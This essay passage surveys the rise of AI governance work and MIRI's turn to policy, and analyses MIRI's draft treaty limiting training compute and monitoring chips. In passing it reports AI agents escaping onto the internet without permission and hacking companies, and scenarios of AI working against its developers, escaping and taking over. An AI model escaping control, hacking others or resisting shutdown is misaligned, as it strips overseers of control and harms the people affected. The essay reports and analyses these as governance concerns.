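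But expertise in one set of policies makes other policies look less serious. A think tank that employs former security officials will usually be asked about competition with China, and export controls help America stay ahead, while a halt would need China's agreement. Someone who wanted both export controls and a halt could argue that scarce chips are easier to count, but supporters of the controls usually argued that they would help America win. One campaigner for a pause in AI development has written that many effective altruist institutions did not want to fund public advocacy because it could reduce their influence. A halt could drop off the agenda without anyone rejecting it, because almost no one with a grant and an office in Washington had the job of proposing it.

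### Researchers and advocates

In 2025 the head of a small Washington advocacy group tried to measure the imbalance between researchers and advocates in US AI governance. He counted 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers per advocate.

He worked from organisations' websites, with some help from LinkedIn. He counted people with titles such as "researcher", "fellow" or "policy analyst" as researchers, and those in government relations, communications or engagement as advocates. He classified managers and support staff by the work they supervised or supported, and counted some people as half-time. He left out government employees, most professors, technical alignment researchers, anyone working mainly on recruitment or fundraising, and people who seemed to oppose all regulation. He described many of his decisions as snap judgments. He did not publish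 the list of names, so outsiders would have to repeat the work to check it.

Different choices would change the ratio, but researchers would still outnumber advocates by a wide margin. He excluded his own group's ten staff because it was running out of money. Counting all ten as advocates would have made the ratio about 3.1 to one. He also excluded the 22 staff of Epoch AI, which studies trends in the technology, and counting them as researchers would have raised it to 4.0 to one. Researchers often brief officials as well. When he assumed that each spends a tenth of their time doing so and is half as effective as a specialist, he still found 180 researchers to 65 advocates, or nearly three to one.

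He thought the proportions should be reversed, because research in this field helps only if someone uses it to change what AI companies do, and so its value depends on how many people are bringing it to lawmakers. He added that much of the research did not discuss any particular law and was several steps away from anyone who could vote on one.

He was asking donors to support work like his own, which is a reason for some caution. His count also excludes government employees, so it misses the most effective route this network had found. Neither Buchanan in the White House nor anyone else who had moved from a think tank into a federal department would have counted as an advocate. The field got its threshold into an executive order despite having few lobbyists, but it had little capacity for anything that required outside pressure, such as getting a bill through Congress against the companies'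 wishes.

### The accusation of buying influence

In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, which made Open Philanthropy's role in Washington widely known. It reported that the funder was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows. Horizon fellows worked on AI or biosecurity for three senators leading the Senate's AI legislation, and for a fourth, Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for advanced AI. Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments. Lazzaro (2023), in *Fortune*, summed up the findings as covert influence.

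The financial ties made the story compelling. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in its rival Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants, sat on Anthropic's board. The funder's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president, and Matheny was a trustee of the body that helps oversee Anthropic.

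Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said that fellows had a conflict of interest if they worked on laws that could affect their funder's interests. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. Horizon's Zwetsloot replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies, select people for their views on AI risk or choose the offices they went to. Open Philanthropy said that it had not helped choose or place fellows and that money did not motivate it. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to charity, and in 2025 he transferred his shares, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity.

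The denial about selection was not entirely convincing. Politico found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said it would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said it valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. Alstott had also asked recipients of his licensing plan to keep it and his name off the public internet. RAND explained that the plan was unfinished, but he still should not have asked them to withhold his name if he wanted the public to trust his advice.

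Other critics objected to the subject matter. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy, which were already hurting people. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought that Congress would pay attention to AI only once, and that one side was using up the opportunity. RAND answered that analysts could discuss both kinds of risk. The executive order supports RAND's answer, because it had long sections on discrimination, workers and privacy as well as the one on frontier models. Congress passed no broad AI law that year, so the argument that it would pay attention only once remains untested.

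Raji also thought that licensing would protect the companies already at the top, since few others could afford to comply. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, argued that rules for frontier models would instead burden OpenAI and Anthropic and leave smaller developers alone. He was largely right about thresholds, since the order's threshold of 10^26 operations initially covered no existing model. Licensing could still burden a newcomer trying to catch up with the leaders. Sam Altman of OpenAI favoured licences and Jack Clark of Anthropic opposed them, so it is unlikely that the network was simply carrying out the industry's wishes.

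Conservatives later connected the story to broader complaints. In a 2024 letter to RAND, Cruz linked the executive order to censorship of social media and called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies. That description was wrong, because Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune. The attack still had political consequences, because a network that had tried to look neutral was now associated with a Democratic president. The Washington Examiner made the fairer point that donors often support people who already agree with them. Donors' preferences can then gain weight in policy debates without the donors giving any orders.

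Critics and supporters agreed that Congress and the federal departments had very few people who understood AI, and that organisations that could lend them some were bound to become influential. Zwetsloot said he hoped such fellowships would one day be unnecessary. Anyone with money and suitable people, including MIRI's supporters, could have lent staff in the same way.

### Rationalists inside the network

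Most of these organisations belonged to the effective altruism movement, but rationalists were involved from the start, some in important positions.

Muehlhauser had the most influence. He wrote for LessWrong and ran MIRI from 2011 to 2015 before he joined Open Philanthropy. There he investigated the $55 million grant that created CSET and recommended most of the gifts to RAND, so he helped decide who would advise the US government on AI.

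The rationalists clearly influenced GovAI. The Future of Humanity Institute had sponsored Overcoming Bias, the blog where Yudkowsky published *Politics is the Mind-Killer*. In his research agenda, Dafoe thanked Yudkowsky, MIRI's Nate Soares, Katja Grace, Carl Shulman and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had given money to MIRI for years. He cited Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter and a 2015 study by Grace, which MIRI had published, about the physicist Leo Szilard's efforts to reduce the danger from nuclear weapons.

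Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who had told Critch that he avoided trying to shift power between groups, later took a senior post at the government's new AI Safety Institute. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* treated his appointment as proof that believers in an AI apocalypse had captured policy, and quoted his estimate of a 50% chance of doom once AI reached human level.

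Matheny, Toner and Alstott are better described as effective altruists or people close to that movement, and Buchanan and most of CSET's senior staff came from universities and government. Counting all of them as rationalists would overstate LessWrong's role in early AI governance.

MIRI and the forum as a whole stayed out of AI governance, but several individual rationalists did not. Muehlhauser had spent years in the community that used the mind-killer slogan, yet he went on to finance policy work on a far larger scale than MIRI ever did, after moving to an organisation with different habits and much more money. The arguments he had helped to spread at MIRI reached Washington through people who mostly did not share MIRI's conclusion that the technical work was failing, and who were not calling for a halt to AI development.

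## How rationalist organisations turned to policy

MIRI lost confidence in its main research programme more than two years before it turned to governments. Its leaders spent 2021 and 2022 looking for another plan, and made policy an objective only in 2023, after ChatGPT had drawn public attention to AI. Several smaller groups linked to the rationalists took up policy around the same time.

### The years without a plan

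In December 2020 Nate Soares, then MIRI's chief executive, wrote that a research push begun in 2017 had largely failed. Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort, and he had no replacement to announce. Over the next two years MIRI supported its remaining research on a smaller scale and helped set up a shared office for other AI safety groups. It also published long conversations in which Yudkowsky and other researchers argued about how bad the situation was. At the end of 2022, according to a forum user called Roko, MIRI had 11 people on its payroll and about $20 million in assets, so it could have afforded to try some policy work.

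Yudkowsky's mood in this period was bleak. On April Fools' Day 2022 he announced on LessWrong that MIRI's new strategy was to help humanity "die with dignity", and many readers took him seriously. He measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival, so that anyone who doubled those odds earned one point, however low they were to begin with. Small improvements counted on this measure, though he had dismissed them as not pivotal in his older writing on pivotal acts. Even a campaign that would probably fail could therefore be worth running, but MIRI still did not start one.

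### The *TIME* essay

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Yudkowsky did not sign it because, as he wrote in *TIME* a week later, he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. He believed the most likely result of building superhuman AI under anything like present conditions was that everyone on Earth would die. He was also appalled that OpenAI intended to have some future AI do the alignment research.

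He asked for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Governments would shut down the big computing clusters, track every GPU sold, and set a ceiling on training compute that they would lower as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he argued, the others should be willing to destroy it from the air. He also argued that nuclear powers should make clear that they would run some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

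Eighteen months earlier, Yudkowsky had told other researchers that governments could not save the world unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over AI. Now he was asking governments to accept something close to that, partly because his opinion of the public had changed. Friends had told him that when people outside the industry first heard about the risk of extinction from AI, they often replied that perhaps nobody should build it. He wrote that this gave him a tiny flash of hope, after 20 years of trying to persuade people inside the industry.

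The essay was the most viewed page on *TIME*'s website for a week, according to Harlan Stewart of MIRI's communications team, and a reporter raised it at a White House briefing.

### Why MIRI changed its objectives

During 2023 MIRI adopted three objectives, which it explained in a strategy update in January 2024. It would try to increase the chance of an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, explain its view of the danger to a broad audience, and continue some research, including a reduced amount of alignment work. It expected to prioritise policy and communications over research.

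MIRI wanted the halt to last until people understood such systems far better and could keep them away from careless or malicious users. If governments would not agree to a halt, it wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to stop a dangerous project later. MIRI's leaders, Yudkowsky and Soares, did not want to give up superintelligence forever. They hoped that people would use the time to make themselves more intelligent, perhaps by running copies of human minds on computers, and then solve alignment.

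MIRI gave two reasons for the change. The first was pessimism about solving alignment in time. It saw little relevant progress anywhere in the field, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more capable than some of its staff had expected. In a poll of most of its researchers in the autumn of 2023, the median forecast for the arrival of AGI was nine years away. (The mean was 14.6 years, but one person had answered 52.)

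The second reason was hope that governments might act. The *TIME* essay and a podcast interview with Yudkowsky had been better received than MIRI expected. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, had publicly warned of the danger, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. In December 2023 MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, was one of 16 people invited to a Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios".

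Soares had announced the failure of the research in 2020, so pessimism alone cannot explain why MIRI waited until 2023. MIRI's own explanation, which casts its delay in a flattering light, is that the obstacles to an enforced international agreement had seemed so obvious that it kept putting more hope in a technical solution, even though the technical work was going badly. This explanation fits the strategy Yudkowsky had set out in his chapter on global risk and does not involve the mind-killer norm.

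MIRI thought policy work was very unlikely to save anyone, but every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to. It also hoped to have laws and precedents ready in case a smaller AI disaster frightened governments into acting, much as Milton Friedman had recommended keeping economic ideas ready for a crisis.

A second strategy document, in the spring of 2024, covered communications. MIRI wrote that it wanted to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Its main audience was policymakers and their staff, followed by the people who advise them, especially those with national security backgrounds. It did not expect to convince most AI experts and did not think it needed to.

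### New teams and a legal limit

When Bourgon, MIRI's chief operating officer, became chief executive, Soares became president, which left Soares freer to write and speak. Gretta Duleba led communications and Lisa Thiergart led research. In 2024 Thiergart and Peter Barnett became the first two members of a Technical Governance Team, which MIRI hoped to expand to five to eight people by the end of the year. According to Stewart, the team would look for weaknesses in AI companies' own safety policies, answer official requests for comment and advise policymakers.

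To outsiders, MIRI seemed to do little at first. When Roko asked what it was doing, an employee replied that 2024 looked quiet largely because MIRI was carrying out its change of direction. At the end of that year, a reader complained that MIRI's annual update barely mentioned anything it had done. MIRI conceded that donors might reasonably wait until it made a proper appeal.

In 2025, the governance team published a research agenda and the draft agreement for a halt. It also took part in the working groups that wrote the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, where it tried to get the rules to cover misaligned systems. MIRI (2025) reported that in November Bourgon testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons, and the researcher Aaron Scher spoke to the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers about how to verify an agreement on AI.

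MIRI also works in Washington, but as a charity it may not do a "substantial" amount of lobbying, and the law does not define "substantial". A charity can avoid this vagueness by choosing a fixed limit based on its budget. A charity that spends as much as MIRI did in 2025 would have a limit of about $530,000 a year, and could use no more than a quarter of that to urge the public to contact legislators about a particular bill. MIRI has concentrated on work that does not count towards the limit, and leaves much of the direct lobbying to allied groups with a different legal status.

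### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The communications team's largest project was Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. The title leaves out some conditions. They claim that everyone will die if anybody builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI. A very different method, or a much deeper understanding, could change the conclusion.

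The book, written for readers with no technical background, makes largely the same argument as MIRI's essay *The Problem*. Its middle section is a story about a fictional AI called Sable, which escapes its developers and eventually kills humanity. The book then explains why alignment is harder than most engineering problems and calls on governments to stop the race.

The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. People who agree about little else endorsed it, including Bengio, the economist Ben Bernanke, the actor Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. Critics were divided. Clara Collier, who is close to the rationalists and edits the magazine *Asterisk*, complained that the book's case still relied on a sudden leap in AI's abilities, an assumption the authors hardly defended.

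MIRI reported that several members of Congress had said the book affected their thinking, but admitted that it was too early to judge the result. In a LessWrong post a year after publication, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) assessed how the book had aged. They pointed to incidents in the summer of 2026 in which AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet without permission and hacked other companies. These incidents support the book's claim that developers cannot reliably control what they train, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a far stronger system would kill everyone.

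### Money, staff and work to late 2026

The change is easy to see in MIRI's accounts. MIRI's *Financial Statements* for 2025, which outside auditors checked, give these figures:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | $3.25 million | $1.76 million |
| Outreach | $1.76 million | $3.80 million |
| Management and fundraising | $1.47 million | $2.09 million |
| Total | $6.48 million | $7.66 million |

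MIRI's research spending fell from half of its total spending to 23%, while outreach rose from 27% to half. Advertising spending rose from $250 to about $350,000. Because MIRI counts most of its governance work as research, it spent even less on alignment than the research figure. Yet the notes to the same accounts still describe its work as the study of "the mathematical underpinnings of intelligent behavior".

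The book brought in about $378,000 that year but cost far more to produce and promote. MIRI's reserves were shrinking, and in December 2025 it held its first fundraiser in six years. It then had about seven full-time communications staff, including Yudkowsky and Soares, and its median budget projection for 2026 was $8 million.

MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that MIRI raised $3.4 million towards a target of $6 million, including a $1.6 million matching grant. About 350 people gave, 195 of them for the first time. Then an anonymous donor added $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million, more than MIRI had spent in any of the previous seven years. Together, the gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. MIRI wanted to stop companies from training larger models, but Moskovitz's fortune had also paid for most of CSET and much of GovAI,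 whose proposals would let companies continue.

In 2026 MIRI tried to reach more people. It started AI StopWatch, a daily news service that also covers jobs, privacy and robots, hoping that readers interested in those subjects would keep reading and see the argument about extinction. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) lists six new papers by the governance team and an article in *The Hill*, a newspaper read in Congress, that called for the US government to lead a global halt. In June MIRI asked its readers to contact their representatives and ask them to support a halt. The request named no bill, so it probably did not count as lobbying under the tax rules.

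The governance team also planned a research fellowship for 2026. *Technical AI Governance research at MIRI* put the number of places at 5 to 20, depending on how strong the applicants were. By early December MIRI had published memos for officials on China's willingness to negotiate and on why people may soon be unable to switch off a rogue AI agent.

### Whether MIRI left research too early

One critic in the community predicted that MIRI's turn to policy would gain it little political influence but would discourage people from technical research. A dissenter on MIRI's staff agreed that pushing for policy made sense in the short term, but wanted research to remain a large part of the work. The dissenter thought MIRI could do the most good with technical arguments aimed at regulators, government scientists and decision-makers at AI companies, and expected more from influencing the companies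 than from new laws in the next one to three years.

MIRI answered that alignment research was progressing far too slowly, at MIRI and elsewhere, and that only slowing AI down would give researchers enough time. The order of events partly supports MIRI. Its leaders had lost hope in their main programme long before they had a policy plan, so they did not drop promising work to lobby. They also continued a small amount of alignment research, and the Technical Governance Team took on part of what the dissenter had asked for.

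Still, the failure of MIRI's programme is weak evidence that other programmes will fail. MIRI judged that most of the field was working on irrelevant problems, but many alignment researchers disagree. If those researchers are right, MIRI's warnings could drive away people who would have made progress. Nobody has measured whether this has happened.

The doubt about MIRI's policy skill is harder to answer. MIRI had recruited its staff for mathematics and programming, and in 2024 a supporter of the change asked whether they could do policy work, which is a very different job. Nearly two years later, Bourgon, Soares and the governance researchers were still holding most of the meetings with officials, and MIRI was advertising for people with policy experience. It said that officials found the team's papers useful and that its conversations with them had become more productive. That is encouraging,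 but the officials may have been being polite, and MIRI was asking for donations when it reported this.

Some potential donors to MIRI hesitated because they wanted better evidence, and an employee acknowledged in the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* that this was reasonable. One commenter asked which projects had succeeded, how MIRI could tell, and what they showed about the team's ability to carry out the next ones. MIRI was not well placed to answer, because it still hoped to hire someone to measure which arguments worked. It has since pointed to a survey of people's views before and after a talk Soares gave at Harvard.

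In November 2026 MIRI launched an advertising campaign with the creative agency Don't Panic, with plans for cinemas and for outdoor advertisements in New York. The film's message is that the public never agreed to the risks of superintelligence. In *rcc's Shortform*, the LessWrong user rcc (2026) objected that the film neither defines superintelligence nor explains why it would kill anyone. rcc added that viewers might confuse the term with "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's new name for AI in general. Another user thought the film was fine, because plenty of people already distrust AI companies and have heard that AI might kill everyone. rcc's comment scored 34 for being worth reading and −14 for agreement, which LessWrong members vote on separately.

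### The Center for AI Policy

Other groups took on the lobbying that MIRI could not do. Thomas Larsen, a former MIRI researcher, founded the Center for AI Policy in Washington in 2023 to persuade Congress to pass strong safety laws. The lawyer Jason Green-Lowe later took over as director. In 2024 the group published a draft bill to create a federal agency that would license the most dangerous AI systems and could stop them in an emergency. Although the group's founder and arguments came from the rationalist community, its daily work was meeting with congressional staff.

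In May 2025 Green-Lowe announced that the group's usual donors had turned it down and that it would have to close within weeks unless others stepped in. It shut down later that year for lack of money. Green-Lowe, who had counted 3.6 researchers for every advocate in American AI governance, blamed the closure on donors' preference for research. The donors may equally have doubted that his group was achieving much. The rationalists' first serious attempt at lobbying Congress had lasted about two years, and it ended when lawmakers were paying more attention to AI than ever before.

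### ControlAI

ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, has done much better. Andrea Miotti founded it in London in 2023 after working on policy at Conjecture, an AI safety company that introduced itself on LessWrong in 2022. ControlAI is therefore adjacent to the rationalist community and uses many of the same arguments, but it is a political campaign and does not try to teach people to reason better.

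ControlAI began with narrower campaigns, including one against deepfakes, and started briefing legislators about extinction in November 2024. Its *Superintelligent AI* reports briefings for more than 400 lawmakers in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany, and support from more than 125 in Britain and 30 in Canada. These are the group's own counts, and signing a statement does not commit a lawmaker to vote for a bill. In September 2026, Miotti (2026) urged governments not to wait for another warning in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*. By then there were bills for a ban in both Britain and the United States, as Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

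### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project tries to influence policy by forecasting. Daniel Kokotajlo founded it after he resigned from OpenAI in 2024, having lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. It is the closest of the newer groups to the rationalists. Kokotajlo had once worked with Katja Grace and published a well-known forecast of AI progress on LessWrong in 2021. Larsen joined him from the Center for AI Policy, and Scott Alexander helped write the project's best-known work, the scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025.

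The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which uses AI agents to speed up its own research. By early 2027 the agents do most of the programming, and China steals one of the models. Each generation of models helps build the next, until OpenBrain's staff find signs that their latest system is working against them. A small committee must then decide whether to slow down and risk losing the lead.

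The scenario has two endings. In one, the committee carries on, and within a few years the AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, it switches to systems that people can monitor more easily, and humanity survives, but a handful of people gain enormous power. The authors said neither was a recommendation. A reader could conclude that governments should act before such a committee has to meet, but the project left the lobbying to others.

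The *AI 2027* team later moved its expected dates back by a few years, which made the scenario easier to criticise. In November 2026, the independent evaluator METR reported on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) cited a calculation by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that *AI 2027* does not reach the same speed-up until about March 2027. In this respect, events were ahead of a scenario that many people had thought extreme, but that does not mean the rest of the scenario will come true.

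The report also moved people who had stayed out of political fights. One of them, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, now thought that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, records that Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. Jurkovic told LessWrong readers that most people without technical skills in AI safety were following plans that would take too long, and that they should instead press the companies directly, lobby California for a law or an executive order, or be ready to lobby Congress and the White House if a much worse incident occurred.

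## What a ban on frontier AI training would contain

In November 2025 MIRI's Technical Governance Team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed version of the halt that MIRI wants. It contains fifteen articles of treaty text and gives the reasoning and arms control precedents for each. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues call their numbers guesses and admit that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, has the same thresholds, and a conference version of the paper (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) followed in July.

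Under the first article, members would promise not to build superintelligence or let anyone in their territory build it. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors can't test an AI for this ability before it exists, and testing it afterwards would be too late. The other articles therefore restrict what a developer would need to build superintelligence, mainly large numbers of chips and new research. They also treat any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build it.

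### Who would join

The United States and China would start the agreement and then recruit every other country. Together they would form an Executive Council, which could add members later and would act only by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would run inspections and keep the thresholds up to date. Its director-general could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

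Scher and colleagues start with the United States and China because most frontier development happens there. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, some other developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

Taiwan is a special difficulty because its factories make most of the world's AI chips and China claims the island as its territory. The draft's solution comes from nuclear treaties. Taiwan does not belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under an arrangement with the United States.

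Other countries would have a practical reason to join. Members could own large clusters of AI chips and buy new chips under supervision, while countries that stayed out would be unable to buy them and might also face sanctions.

The obvious objection to a ban is that Washington and Beijing would never agree to one. Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025, and reply that leaders who understood the danger would act. MIRI adds that political will often seems absent until a crisis suddenly produces it. But a leader could accept that the danger is real and still prefer to race because they distrusted the other side. The United States would also give up its technological lead. Scher and colleagues list this as a drawback, and an American president would have to defend it at home.

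They therefore sketch a gradual route. The two governments would first promise not to use AI to attack power grids, hospitals or banks, and would begin tracking their own chips. Next they would set up secure lines of communication and warn each other of major training runs. Then they would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them before signing the full agreement. A small part of this has begun. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (late November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But a hotline is much easier to agree on than a limit, and countries can have one for decades without disarming.

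### Which training runs would stop

The draft sorts training runs by the number of operations they use.

| Training run | Operations (FLOP) | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Up to 10^22 | No restriction |
| Medium | 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval in advance, then monitoring |
| Large | Above 10^24 | Banned |
| Further training of a model that already exists | Above 10^23 | Banned |

For a medium run, the developer would show inspectors the code, the data and an estimate of the total computation. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would each have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list. Inspectors could ask for copies of the partly trained model, and the Technical Body could pause the run if it saw worrying behaviour. The Technical Body could also make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, even for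 runs large enough to be banned.

The lower limit in the last row deals with existing models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations each, and had put the parameters of many online for anyone to download. A treaty could not get those copies back, but it could try to stop people from making them much more capable through *post-training*, further training after the main run.

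The ban would begin at a hundredth of the computing threshold in the American rules and a tenth of the European one. Those laws only require developers to take steps such as testing and reporting. Scher and colleagues set the limit so low because nobody knows how much computation produces a dangerous model, and because better algorithms will achieve more with the same amount of computation. They compare the limit to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the great powers to scrap warships they already had.

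People could still use existing AI. The draft restricts training much more tightly than *inference*, which means running a finished model to answer questions or do work. A company could keep offering its current chatbot, as long as its chips were in a monitored building, but it could not train a better one.

### A worked example

The approximation of six operations per parameter per token makes it possible to check a real model against these limits. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token. The smaller number is the right one here, because the unused parameters do almost no arithmetic. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is:

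6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This agrees with Scher and colleagues' figure of 3 × 10^24. The run was more than three times the ban's threshold. To stay within the limit, DeepSeek would have had to stop training after about 4.5 trillion tokens, less than a third of its data. Mistakenly using all 671 billion parameters in the calculation would give 6 × 10^25, which is 18 times too high.

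Other models fall on both sides of the line:

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hobbyist's model (invented) | 1 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^21 | Unrestricted |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | Needs approval |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | Banned |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Banned |

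The formula leaves out post-training, which can be substantial. DeepSeek-R1, a version of DeepSeek-V3 with extra training in step-by-step reasoning, took about 4 × 10^24 operations in total.

The draft would do more than hold the leading companies at their current level. A laboratory training a new general-purpose model from scratch would be allowed less computation than DeepSeek used in 2024. It could make up for some of the difference with better algorithms discovered since then, if those algorithms were on the approved list.

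### Finding and watching the chips

A country can't directly count the training runs in another country, but it can count the chips. The draft uses Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, as its unit of measurement. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a registered and monitored building. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Very few private individuals own that much hardware, although a well-funded university laboratory might.

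Sixteen chips are too few to break the ban quickly. With efficient settings, they would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Larger clusters are faster, so Scher and colleagues want governments to register them first:

| Cluster size (H100s) | Time to reach the ban at 10^24 | Target for registering all such clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
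| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The targets mostly follow the times in the middle column, so a government would find each kind of cluster at about the time that cluster could finish a banned run. The treaty text, however, gives countries 120 days to find and register every covered cluster. Negotiators would have to choose between the two schedules, and the two-year target for the smallest clusters looks more realistic than 120 days.

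To find the chips, governments could require owners to report them and compare the reports with manufacturers' sales records. Satellite images can show large data centres and the power lines that feed them. An H100 uses 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need 7 megawatts before cooling. Inspectors could check any site with unexplained power use, including aluminium smelters, for hidden computers. Governments could also interview the technicians who build data centres and offer asylum to people who report a secret one.

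New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors inside them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors would track each chip from the factory to a registered building. Factories that could not be monitored would have to stop making AI chips.

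Inspectors would then have to check what the chips were doing. With 2025 methods, training a large model requires much faster connections between chips than running one does, so slow cables would let a data centre run models for customers but make a large training run impractical. Inspectors could also measure power use, install cameras and repeat some of the declared work to check the results. If none of this gave enough assurance, the owner would have to turn the chips off.

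Chips that reported on their own use would make many of these visits unnecessary, but such chips aren't ready yet. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate from the Center for a New American Security that reliable versions were two to five years away, and they knew of no significant progress since.

### Hidden data centres

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find a secret cluster of around 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. They estimate that between 100,000 and a million H100s had already been smuggled into China by 2025, which makes detection harder because sales records would miss many chips.

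A hidden site with 1,000 H100s could break the ban in 12 days. But it would need more than three years to perform 10^26 operations, roughly as many as the largest training runs in 2025. Detection therefore works best against the projects that could pass the frontier quickly, as long as algorithms do not improve much in the meantime.

A more serious weakness in the inspection rules is that China and the United States, the two countries most able to cheat, could each veto inspections of their own sites. A country that suspected a secret site could ask for a *challenge inspection*, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the Executive Council, on which both countries would sit, would first have to approve the inspection by consensus. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having each country run its own intelligence effort and by giving both of them everything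 the Technical Body learns. A veto would also look suspicious. Still, in the most important case, where one of the two is suspected of cheating, the other would rely mainly on its own intelligence.

The draft also leaves existing chips intact, which shortens what arms control experts call breakout time, the interval between deciding to cheat and succeeding. If governments destroyed the chips and the factories, a cheater might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues kept the chips because they are useful and in the hope that inspections will be good enough. Keeping them makes the treaty easier to accept but riskier if inspections fail.

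### Better algorithms and the limits on research

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. After four years, a training run of 10^24 operations would achieve what takes 81 times as many today, close to the largest runs of 2025. To prevent that, the ban's threshold would have to fall from 10^24 to about 1.2 × 10^22 operations. The 16 unmonitored chips that now need two years to reach the threshold would then need nine days. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

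The draft would restrict research as well as training. The restrictions would cover research into better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways of training across many scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips. The Technical Body would prohibit some of this research and label the rest "controlled", which means that governments would monitor it. Members would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would remain legal as long as it did not make AI more capable in general.

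The ban would not have to be perfect, since any slowing of progress would keep the threshold useful for longer. Scher and colleagues worry more about sudden discoveries. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the necessary computation by a factor of seven in one step. An entirely different kind of AI might need few specialized chips, in which case counting chips would achieve little.

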